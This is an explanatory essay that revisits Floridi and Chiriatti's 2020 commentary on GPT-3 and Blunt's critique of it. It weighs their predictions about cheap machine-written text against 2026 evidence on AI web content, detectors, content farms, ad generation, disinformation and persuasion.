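# Massimo Chiriatti and Luciano Floridi on the social consequences of GPT-3

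## The 2020 paper and the reasoning behind its predictions

*GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* is a fourteen-page commentary by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in November 2020. A few months earlier, the company OpenAI had given selected users access to GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text). Most of the commentary is about what GPT-3 was and what it could not do. The last section predicts how writing and reading would change once a machine could produce good prose at almost no cost.

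Floridi, who founded the philosophy of information, was then at the Oxford Internet Institute and now directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, according to *Luciano Floridi*, an interview by ISSNAF, an association of Italian scholars in North America. Chiriatti was at IBM Italia and moved to Lenovo in October 2021, according to UNLEASH's *Massimo Chiriatti*.

GPT-3 only continues text that a user gives it, called the prompt. It calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the model in the OpenAI paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They reported that it had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten times more than earlier models of the same design. They also found that a few examples in the prompt were often enough to get it to translate, answer questions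 or correct grammar, with no further training.

Few people could try GPT-3 at first. OpenAI (2020) launched it in June 2020 as a "text in, text out" service for approved users and kept a waiting list until November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Floridi and Chiriatti had access. They gave GPT-3 the first sentence of Jane Austen's unfinished novel *Sanditon*, which describes a carriage overturning on a bad road. The continuation was quite unlike Austen's but a sensible guess at what follows an accident. They also gave it four lines of a Dante sonnet in Italian. The results impressed them, even though they supposed that most of the training text was English.

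### The lawn mower

The commentary's argument starts with a mowed lawn. Ambrogio is a robot mower (a real product, and Floridi owns one) and Alice is a person. They differ in their bodies, internal processes and behaviour, but nobody can tell with full certainty from the grass which of them mowed it.

Floridi and Chiriatti borrow the terms "reversible" and "irreversible" from computing. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so anyone who knows the output knows the input, and the gate is reversible. An exclusive-or gate gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It is irreversible because someone who sees only the output of 1 cannot tell which input was 1. Many answers are irreversible in the same sense, because one cannot tell from the answer alone whether a human or a machine gave it. Both would answer "Paris" if asked for the capital of France. The same is true of sums and yes-or-no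 questions, and according to Floridi and Chiriatti, even a wrong answer does not reveal its source.

Chiriatti and Floridi made an exception for what they call semantic questions, which take some grasp of meaning and context and perhaps some experience of the world. In 2020, the answer to a question such as "How many feet fit in a shoe?" could still show that it came from a machine, though they added the qualification "at least until now".

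This supports a thesis Floridi set out in 2017, that solving a problem well no longer requires intelligence. Ambrogio's lawn may be as good as Alice's, but that does not make Ambrogio like Alice in any respect. The Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is human, can therefore rule out intelligence in a machine that fails, but it leaves the question open for one that passes.

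A thesis of that kind is very hard to refute with anything a machine produces, and Floridi still holds it. In *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, Fontevecchia (2026) presents him as maintaining that AI is agency, something that acts and has effects without understanding anything. Garcia reports in *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* that by December 2026 Floridi was calling the change AI brings "surprising" and still objecting to the word "intelligence".

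### Three tests and the replies to them

Floridi and Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, meaning and ethics to show where it fell short. It correctly gave 6 for x + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 for x + 40000 = 100000. When asked "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?", it wrote a short scene in which a man tells a boy that the answer is ten and the boy moves on to inches in a yard. When asked what it thought of black people, it produced what reads like an interview with a man who makes racist remarks. Floridi and Chiriatti concluded that GPT-3 was an extraordinary piece of technology but about as intelligent as an old typewriter.

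One printed output per prompt is weak evidence, and C. J. Blunt (2021) examined it in detail in *Imitating Imitation*, a reply on Blunt's own website. Floridi and Chiriatti do not report how many times they ran each prompt, or whether the output they printed was typical, the best or the worst. They also do not report the settings, including the temperature, which controls how often the program picks a less likely next word. At zero the same prompt always gets the same continuation, and at high values the text drifts into nonsense. Without knowing the temperature, nobody can tell whether the shoe scene reflects the model or that setting.

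The shoe prompt, as printed, also ends with a closing quotation mark that has no opening one. On the web, text that ends like that usually comes from a story or a news article, so the likely continuation is more dialogue, which is what GPT-3 produced. Blunt had no access to GPT-3 and ran the same prompt through its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, whose first two outputs were also scenes with people talking. When Blunt laid the prompt out as a question followed by the word "Answer", GPT-2 gave "One" and credited it to H. L. Mencken. The prompt about race has the same stray mark, and the racist lines in the output belong to a character in the text. Blunt does not doubt that GPT-3 could produce vile material, but objects that this example demonstrates it poorly.

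The arithmetic failure was real, but OpenAI had already documented the weakness. Blunt cites figures from Brown and colleagues showing that GPT-3 correctly answered 94.2% of three-digit subtraction problems and 80.2% of three-digit addition problems, but only about 25% of problems with four digits and 10% with five. Floridi and Chiriatti chose a problem well past the point where accuracy collapses. Blunt is more interested in the problems GPT-3 solved. Only 2 of 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems appeared in the training text with their answers, so GPT-3 cannot have been copying the rest.

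Blunt also criticizes the lawn argument for depending almost entirely on the words "with full certainty", since no inference from grass or any other observation is ever fully certain. A correct answer to a semantic question also cannot prove that a human gave it. GPT-2 answered "One" to the shoe question once the prompt contained two other silly questions with "One" as the answer. In a later reply, Sobieszek and Price argued that reversibility comes in degrees, depending on how differently people and machines tend to answer a given question, so even trivia can expose a machine that answers too much of it correctly.

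The tests are now out of date as a measure of what language models can do. Models have since proved major mathematical theorems, so GPT-3's mistake on an equation in 2020 is not evidence of a limit on what language models can do in mathematics.

### What the predictions need

Problems with the tests do not undermine the predictions, which never depended on them. Someone who fills a website with machine-written recipes does not need a program that can do algebra or understand shoes. The predictions assume that the text is good enough to publish, costs almost nothing to produce, and does not show who wrote it.

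Floridi and Chiriatti stated flatly in 2020 that GPT-3 writes better than many people. They had their own trials and an article by Elkins and Chun, *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?*, to support this. For their claim about whether readers can tell a machine's writing from a person's, they relied on the lawn analogy. This is odd, because much better evidence was available in a paper they do not cite. Brown and colleagues had found that readers correctly told GPT-3's news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

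The prediction that the text would be cheap was the least secure. Chiriatti and Floridi quote an estimate of $12 million for training GPT-3 but give no price for a page of its output, and OpenAI was then describing its models as "very expensive to run". The prediction therefore depended on costs falling and on access widening. OpenAI still controlled access, and it had much the same worry as Chiriatti and Floridi. It reviewed applications before they could go live, cut off uses such as spam, and singled out tools for the "frictionless generation" of large amounts of text as especially open to misuse.

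Blunt rejects the paper's tests but accepts its predictions. The reply calls Floridi and Chiriatti's discussion of harms "compelling" and adds that believable text with no basis in fact, such as fabricated research data, may be more worrying than garbage. Blunt's criticism of the lawn example even supports the predictions, because if the right prompt can get almost any answer from a model, more text is irreversible than Floridi and Chiriatti thought.

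### The predictions in order

The table follows the order of the commentary's last section. "Semantic garbage" is Chiriatti and Floridi's term for worthless text that people publish because it costs nothing to make. A person in a filter bubble mostly sees material that fits their existing tastes and opinions. The authors cite McGuffie and Newhouse, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), on disinformation.

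| Prediction | How firmly | Evidence or example in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI services write or draft everyday texts: translations, minutes, manuals, reports, recipes | "may", soon | The authors' own trials; Elkins and Chun |
| Writers have less work, in the old sense of writing | "will" | Newspapers already use software for market and sports reports; Microsoft announced that it was replacing dozens of MSN journalists |
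| Those who still write learn to "prompt & collate": shape prompts, then choose and combine the results | "will need to" | A *Guardian* article that editors assembled from GPT-3 outputs |
| Software fills gaps in damaged or unfinished texts | "will" | An AI completion of Schubert's Symphony No. 8 |
| Readers get used to not knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text | "will have to"; "probably" they will not notice or mind | The mowed lawn; clean dishes |
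| Some texts improve, with fewer typos; others pick up people's bad habits | "may" for the gain, "will probably" for the habits | Badly written instruction manuals |
| Classics divide into human-only works and works with software in them; prize rules change | "will", one day; "may" for the prizes | AIVA, a music program that the French rights society SACEM recognises as a composer |
| The tools get better once the public has them | "will" | None |
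| The amount of text shoots up and strains storage | "will" | A comparison with plastic objects |
| Semantic garbage spreads | "will" | Cheap novels; predatory journals |
| Online advertising and clickbait gain a tool that can target the individual reader | "will" | The business models of online companies |
| Fake news and disinformation get a boost | "may" | McGuffie and Newhouse |
| Polarisation and filter bubbles increase | "is likely to" | None beyond the argument that software can fit text to a reader's tastes |

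Chiriatti and Floridi's confidence in their predictions does not match the evidence they had. They write that text "will" explode in volume, a prediction their claim about garbage directly depends on, and base this on an analogy with plastic. For disinformation they write only "may", although they had research on GPT-3 to cite. The difference is reasonable, because the growth of text depends on price. When a page costs nothing to make, even a tiny expected return justifies publishing it, and the effort of writing no longer weeds out worthless pages. Disinformation has more effect only if some people want to lie and others believe them, and cheaper text doesn't guarantee either.

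The claim about filter bubbles is the most vulnerable. Chiriatti and Floridi base it on a combination of automatic text, advertising that pays for attention, and fake news, so being wrong about any of these would weaken the conclusion. The claim about prompting and collating, by contrast, requires only that the tools be useful and that their output still need an editor.

Floridi and Chiriatti give no quantities in their predictions, and the only times they give are "soon" and "one day". Evidence can therefore help us judge whether each change goes in the predicted direction and whether the proposed mechanism drives it, but there are no figures to check.

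Floridi and Chiriatti also expected some benefits beyond better manuals and restored texts. Analytics systems would find patterns that people do not immediately see in huge amounts of data, and chatbots and knowledge management would improve dealings between companies and their customers. They spend two or three sentences on these benefits and more on advice. Humanity "will need to be even more intelligent and critical", and businesses should rethink their dependence on advertising, which the authors consider mostly a waste of resources. People may need to mark where the machine's contribution begins, as restorers do when they repair an ancient vase. New ways of assigning responsibility for texts will "probably" be necessary, and so will a better digital culture, starting at home, at school and at work.

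The commentary ends with a mock product warning that the text has been digitally processed but contains "100% pure human semantics", with no added software, and could provoke Luddite reactions in some readers. Chiriatti and Floridi's argument about the lawn implies that nobody could confirm that label from the text alone.

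## How much cheap text there is, and how good it is

Floridi and Chiriatti expected worthless text to spread once text cost almost nothing to produce. People still take as long to read a text as they did before, but publishers don't pay them for that time.

### What an article costs

OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of a word. According to OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022), 1,000 tokens make about 750 words, so a 500-word article takes about 667 tokens. When OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 in October 2020, $100 a month bought 2 million tokens and every further 1,000 cost 8 cents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap*. In late 2026, OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for its strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 50 cents for the small GPT-6 Luna. Hiring people to write web articles costs hundreds of dollars, according to Graphite's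 *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*.

| Writer | Cost of 500 words | Views needed to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $200 | 100,000 |
| GPT-3, October 2020 | 5.3 cents | 27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | 2.7 cents | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna, late 2026 | 0.03 cents | 1 for every six articles |

The $200 fee and the advertising income of $2 per thousand views are assumptions. The costs leave out the prompt and any reasoning the model does before it answers, though OpenAI bills for both.

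Almost all of the fall in price came before the commentary was published. Some people thought GPT-3 was expensive, and Synced (2020) reported fears that start-ups could not afford it, but five cents was already far less than a writer's fee. Even so, very little AI text reached the web for another two years, and it spread only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free and needed no programming, in November 2022. Besides a low price, people needed a tool that anyone could use and text they could publish with little work.

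Plain text takes up too little space to strain the world's storage, which was another of Floridi and Chiriatti's worries. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters and takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a billion such pages take up about 3 terabytes and fit on one hard disk. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, hold an average of 1.59 billion pages with a usable amount of text. At 3 kilobytes each, those pages would take up less than 5 terabytes. Getting GPT-6 Luna to write a billion articles would cost about $330,000, far more than the disks to store them.

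### Four counts of AI text

Four studies from 2026 estimate how much of the web's text language models wrote or edited. Visokay and colleagues took pages of every age and language from the web archive Common Crawl. A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used only English pages from Common Crawl, and the marketing firm Graphite used only English articles from it. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites when they first appeared in the Internet Archive.

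| Study | Sample | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues (April) | New websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite (May) | 55,400 articles published from January 2020 to March 2026 | 49.9% of those from early 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues (August) | 10,000 pages of any age, July 2026 | 10%; over a third of pages published since ChatGPT |
| Visokay and colleagues (October) | 5.1 million pages of any age, 2019 to 2026 | About 24% in August 2026 |

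Much of the spread comes from the many web pages that are too old to have been written with ChatGPT. When Bestvater and colleagues removed everything published before ChatGPT's release, their figure rose from 10% to over a third, close to what Dolezal and colleagues found for new sites.

Graphite's figure is higher partly because it counted only articles and "listicles", which people publish to attract visitors from search engines, and left out pages such as a shop's opening hours. The share also varies by language. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text, against 17.0% of pages with no English.

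That 32.8% is hard to reconcile with Pew's 10%, because both studies sampled English pages from the same archive in the same summer and used the same detector, the free program Open Pangram. AI text that the detector missed can't explain the gap. The corrected share is the share of pages flagged minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose Open Pangram catches 72.5% of AI text, as Visokay and colleagues measured on English test texts, and wrongly flags 1% of human text. Pew's 10% then becomes (10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1), or about 13%.

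A more likely explanation is that the two teams set the program differently. Almost any page it flagged from before ChatGPT must be a false alarm, and Pew's version flagged about 1% of .com pages from those years, while Visokay and colleagues' version flagged about 5%. A more sensitive setting also catches more pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. Visokay and colleagues count those pages, so their 24% is the share of pages with some AI involvement, and the share of words that a machine wrote must be lower. Pew's stricter setting probably misses more AI pages than the calculation above assumes, so the true share for English pages may lie between the two figures.

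Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites, and divided them into six groups. On the highest-ranked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. American government and university sites had about 6%, and .com sites 29.5%. The two lowest-ranked groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. Sites in those groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. AI text on a site like that may well come from a small business saving time on writing, which isn't what Floridi and Chiriatti meant by garbage.

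These figures are all far below the best-known forecast. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Online content includes images and video, which these studies don't cover, but even among new articles the AI share is only about half.

### How far to trust the detectors

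All four studies depend on some version of Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three such programs. It took 495 passages that well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. It then had three leading models write on similar subjects, once from a short plain prompt and once with five passages by the author they were to imitate.

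Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the plainly prompted AI text. They missed 10% to 18% of the imitations overall, and about a quarter or more of those of scientific writing. So a 500-word text, unlike a mowed lawn, often has features that let a program identify whether a person or an AI wrote it. Someone filling a website as cheaply as possible is unlikely to bother with imitation, so detectors should work best on the bulk text that the prediction is about.

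Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 as AI-written, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates trigger some of these false alarms. In other languages, the program caught only 36% of AI test texts, most of which came from 2023-era models. The 17.0% estimate for pages with no English therefore relies on a large correction, and it is too high if the program catches more than 36% of today's AI text. A second detector did little better than chance on the English pages, so the headline figure depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

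Errors of this size matter less when counting AI texts than when judging a single text. If 200 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, a detector that catches 72.5% of those and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest will flag 145 + 36 = 181 pages. The total is close to 200 because the missed pages and the wrongly flagged ones largely cancel out, and a researcher who knows the error rates can correct for the difference. But a person wrote about one in five of the flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues mention that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the prize had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

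### A flat share of new text and a rising total

Graphite found that AI's share of new articles rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, but has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages has risen faster since early 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

AI's share of all text can rise even when its share of new text is flat. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them by AI, then 100 of 1,200 pages, or 8.3%, are AI text after one year. Over the next three years the share rises to 14.3%, 18.8% and 22.2%, and it keeps climbing toward 50% by less each year. A plateau in AI's share of new text should therefore produce a slowing rise in its share of all text, but Visokay and colleagues found the opposite.

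There must be another explanation. If the number of new pages doubled every year, the share in the example would rise from 8.3% to 18.8% and then 29.2%, with no slowdown in the second year. Old pages may also be disappearing, or their owners may be rewriting them with AI. AI text may still be spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as those of shops and local businesses, which would fit with the growth on poorly connected sites.

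Some of the acceleration could also come from the detector. Visokay and colleagues let Open Pangram's accuracy change once, at the start of 2022, and then held it constant. If it detects text from recent models better than text from 2023 models, their estimates overstate the acceleration. Pew's figures for .com pages also accelerate, from 3.8% in early 2024 to 5.5% a year later and 9.4% in early 2026, but they come from the same detector. Graphite's plateau is some evidence against this explanation, since its three detectors, including a commercial version of Pangram, show much the same trend.

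Floridi and Chiriatti predicted that the amount of text would shoot up. These counts show that machines now write a large share of the web, but not how much bigger the web is as a result. Suppose AI wrote half of new articles. The number of new articles has doubled if people wrote as many as before, but it hasn't grown if publishers replaced their writers with AI. We can't tell which happened from the size of Common Crawl, because that depends on how much of the web its operators choose to copy.

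### Is it garbage?

Dolezal and colleagues came closest to testing quality. They compared 33 monthly samples of new websites to see what changed as the share of AI text rose. Sites with AI text were 33% more alike in meaning on their measure and scored about twice as high for cheerfulness. Months with more AI text also had more similar and more cheerful sites overall. The share of false statements didn't rise significantly, although 75% of the American adults they surveyed believed AI was bringing them more errors.

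The result on errors is weak evidence that AI text is accurate. Fifty fact-checkers each checked claims from five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles, or seven or eight a month. Only a large change would show up in samples that small. The result on sameness is weak because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the AI share. Accurate text can also be worthless if it repeats what is already available, such as a fiftieth guide to descaling a kettle.

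Sameness could also make later language models worse, since they learn from the web. Researchers call this feared decline "model collapse", and UTS (2026) credits Jathan Sadowski of Monash University with the name "Habsburg AI". So far, models have still improved enormously while AI text has grown from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter of web pages. Floridi and Chiriatti expected the improvement, writing that the tools would get better once the public had them.

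Floridi and Chiriatti's examples of garbage were cheap novels and predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee. An 80,000-word novel is about 107,000 tokens, which would have cost about $8.50 to generate at GPT-3's launch price and costs $4.30 with GPT-6.2 Astra or 5 cents with GPT-6 Luna. In September 2023, after worries about AI-written titles, Amazon stopped authors from self-publishing more than three new books a day. The limit still allows an author more than a thousand books a year, far more than any human novelist needs. This suggests that Amazon expected a large number of AI-written books, but it doesn't show how many exist or whether anyone buys them.

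The evidence on journals is better, and it extends beyond predatory ones. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *PLOS Biology*, counted formulaic papers that each link a single factor to a single illness using data from NHANES, a large American health survey. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. The team suspected paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers to researchers who need publications. These papers fit the mechanism well because the data are free, software can do the analysis, and a language model can write it up. The timing suggests that language models contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't show which papers a model wrote.

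AI use alone doesn't show that a paper is garbage. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Science Advances*, estimated that language models had helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, based on the sudden popularity of words such as "delves". Many of those authors may have used the models only to improve their English. Visokay and colleagues disclose that they used AI tools to edit their paper for readability, so it counts as AI text by their own definition.

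Mathematics is the strongest evidence that cheap text need not be bad. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, and AI had proved some of the field's most famous open problems. Proofs are unusual because a computer can often check them, which makes wrong ones easier to throw out. Floridi and Chiriatti were right that cheap production lets worthless text through, but their discussion of garbage leaves out that it makes valuable text cheaper too.

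### Supply and attention

Published text doesn't necessarily find readers. Graphite thinks the plateau it found occurred because publishers learned that AI articles do badly in search. In a separate study reported by Axios, Graphite found that people wrote 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search and 82% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Age may explain some of the human-written articles' advantage, since older articles have had longer to build a reputation. Graphite sells advice on getting found in search, and it did not measure how many people read each kind of article.

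AI text is rarest on the roughly 900 most central sites. According to Visokay and colleagues, someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on those sites, though they hold only about 4% of the pages.

Music is a parallel case for which audience figures exist. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. Their audience is small partly because Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations.

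## Advertising, disinformation and readers who cannot tell the source

A text with a small audience can still make money or mislead people. Floridi and Chiriatti's argument that cheap text will also divide readers has five steps:

1. Readers cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and probably do not mind.
2. Websites that live on advertising want clicks, and cheap text helps to get them.
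3. Software can fit a text to the tastes and abilities of each reader.
4. Lies become easier to write and easier to believe.
5. Opinions polarise and filter bubbles multiply.

Some of these steps can fail without affecting the others. A website can profit from clicks without tailoring its articles to individual readers, but the prediction about filter bubbles is doubtful if tailoring has little effect.

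### Can readers tell?

Most participants in one study could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people a mix of real tweets and GPT-3 tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Participants judged 63% of the real tweets to be human, and the same share of GPT-3's. Their confidence that they could tell the difference fell from about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale after they took the test, even before they saw their results.

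Readers have not improved much since. Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, and only 2 of their 24 results on text were clearly better than chance. In one, Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of 66% of stories. The other came from a small study of women who talked with a person or a chatbot. Those who knew their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, and those who didn't know were right 52% of the time. People may miss a lot of AI text because they aren't looking for it.

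Ramos's method makes readers look somewhat worse than they are. It uses the number of judges as the sample size, so two judges can't count as better than chance however well they do. In one such study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

Practice seems to help people recognise AI text a lot. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a test in which five people who regularly write with language models judged 300 non-fiction articles. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, and paraphrasing the AI text or prompting the model to sound human did not fool them. The models dated from 2024, so text from today's models may be harder to recognise. Short training is much less useful, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which it raised accuracy to only about 55%.

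### Do readers mind?

Floridi and Chiriatti compared readers with people who don't care who cleaned the dishes, but that comparison is wrong for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. It found that 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by people, 43% with news led by a journalist with help from AI, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. The comparison fits proofreading better, since 55% were comfortable with AI correcting a journalist's spelling and grammar.

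The evidence on fiction conflicts. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had produced it, according to the abstract in Lewis (2026), *Selling Advice*. They collected their data between March 2023 and June 2024, according to the University of Michigan's business school. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable drop in ratings when the same short story carried an AI label, though readers assumed the labelled story had taken far less time to write. Attitudes may have softened between the two studies, but the later one was not designed to detect a small penalty and can't rule one out.

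Many readers who would object to AI-written text never learn that they have read it. In the Reuters Institute survey, 77% of people used news daily, but only 19% saw AI labels on news every day. Some readers become suspicious without a label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews in which readers accuse a book of being machine-written. Those reviewers may have recognised AI text, or they may have misjudged a human author.

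### Websites that live on clicks

Automated advertising systems place adverts on websites with little regard for their content, so a site can earn money from text that nobody would pay to read. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had found 3,006 "AI content farms", which look like ordinary news outlets but publish a substantial amount of AI text without disclosing it. One of them, News 24, falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the half-time performer. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Adverts for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands appeared with the story.

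NewsGuard's count had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Some of that growth may come from better searching, because NewsGuard had begun using Pangram's detector to find sites automatically. NewsGuard also has a reason to stress the problem, because it sells its list to advertisers who want to avoid such sites. The real total is certainly higher. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone. Neither count measures how many people visit the sites.

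Cheap text may not be enough to attract visitors. Dupré and Christian (2026), *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, report that Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI content mills, then stopped publishing, at least for a time, after an investigation by the magazine Futurism. An old news site comes with a name, links from other sites and perhaps some loyal readers, and a company would have little reason to buy one if a content mill needed only text.

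Floridi and Chiriatti say in a parenthesis, without evidence, that advertising is mostly wasted money. Content farms do waste advertisers' money, but that doesn't show that most advertising is wasted. A better argument might be that adverts often just move customers from one seller to another, so even an advert that works for the company that buys it could be a waste for society as a whole.

Floridi and Chiriatti were more hopeful about customer chatbots, but Illia, Colleoni and Zyglidopoulos (2023), in *Ethical implications of text generation in the age of artificial intelligence*, feared that text generators would increasingly stand between a business and the people it deals with. They also warned of mass manipulation and a flood of low-quality content. Their paper is conceptual, and Floridi and Chiriatti had no data on customers either. A chatbot that answers simple questions at midnight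 could also keep someone with a complicated complaint from reaching a person.

### Does tailoring sell?

Software can learn to write adverts that get more clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of old adverts that differed only in their text and recorded which had the higher click rate. They used this data to train a program that scores advert text, then trained a language model to write text that scores well. In early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or an earlier AI writer that only imitated good adverts. Over ten weeks, the click rate of advertisers with the new model was 6.7% higher than that of advertisers with the earlier one.

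That result does not show whether AI writes better adverts than people, since both groups had an AI writer. A comparison of live adverts on the platform Taboola found click rates of 0.76% for AI adverts and 0.65% for human ones, but MediaPost reports that the two did about equally well under tight statistical controls. Taboola commissioned the study, according to AdNews' *Study* (2026).

Meta's model learned what tends to make people click, and it also did not write for individual readers. Floridi and Chiriatti expected more personal advertising, for which the evidence is weaker. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 400 people compared adverts by AI and by human experts that were matched to personality traits, and 51.1% preferred the AI versions, which is close to a tie. When the adverts used general principles of persuasion, 59.1% preferred the AI versions. The experiment compared AI with people,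 so it doesn't directly measure what tailoring adds, but AI gained its advantage without tailoring.

The best support for tailoring comes from Kapoor and Kumar (2025), who ran a randomised test on WhatsApp with an Indian seller of eco-friendly products. Personalised AI videos had a click rate 6 to 9 percentage points higher than generic videos or personalised images. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, each customer saw an advert only once, and the researchers wonder whether people clicked because the technology was new. The test used video, so its results may not carry over to text.

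### More lies, or more people who believe them?

Floridi and Chiriatti's source on disinformation is a study by McGuffie and Newhouse, which found that GPT-3 could produce convincing extremist text after seeing a few examples. The study didn't show that anyone would read such text or change their mind because of it.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that people who want false news can already find more of it than they could ever read, and that most other people see very little. They concluded that making more of it has little effect unless demand rises or someone finds a better way to distribute it. They also doubted that higher quality or personalisation would make much difference.

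Spitale and colleagues' results mostly support Chiriatti and Floridi on the quality of GPT-3's writing. Participants spotted 89% of GPT-3's false tweets and 92% of the false tweets that people wrote, so GPT-3's were slightly more believable. The gap was larger for true tweets, where participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's as true, compared with 72% of those that people wrote.

One reply is that disinformation can work without convincing anybody. While GPT-3 was still in private testing, Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci of the Knight First Amendment Institute warned of "flooding", or publishing so much that people become confused and other voices get lost. According to Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, the philosopher Justin Khoo argued that bots which crowd out sincere speakers should be regulated, just as spending on political adverts should be. But flooding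 still requires distributing the posts widely enough for people to see them.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and the University of Westminster studied 112 AI falsehoods that had reached tens of millions of views, according to O'Leary (2026), *What's the harm?*. Fact-checkers are more likely to investigate claims that have already spread, so we can't use these cases to estimate how far a typical AI falsehood spreads.

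Chatbots may also be changing distribution. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Huo's NPR report *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described a network of sites with unknown owners. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites. A site with almost no readers of its own can therefore reach voters through a chatbot, which weakens the objection about distribution. But neither report establishes that AI wrote the stories, and NPR did not measure whether they changed any votes.

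Language models can also persuade people directly. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the conversation to the person had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

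This evidence about lies is more worrying than what Floridi and Chiriatti had in 2020, but it goes against their emphasis on fitting text to the reader. Part of Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument still holds, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study, while a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

### Polarisation

Floridi and Chiriatti's last step, polarisation, depends heavily on tailoring texts to their readers. Opinions polarise when people on opposite sides receive texts that push them further apart. A text that moves everyone ten points in the same direction leaves people as far apart as before.

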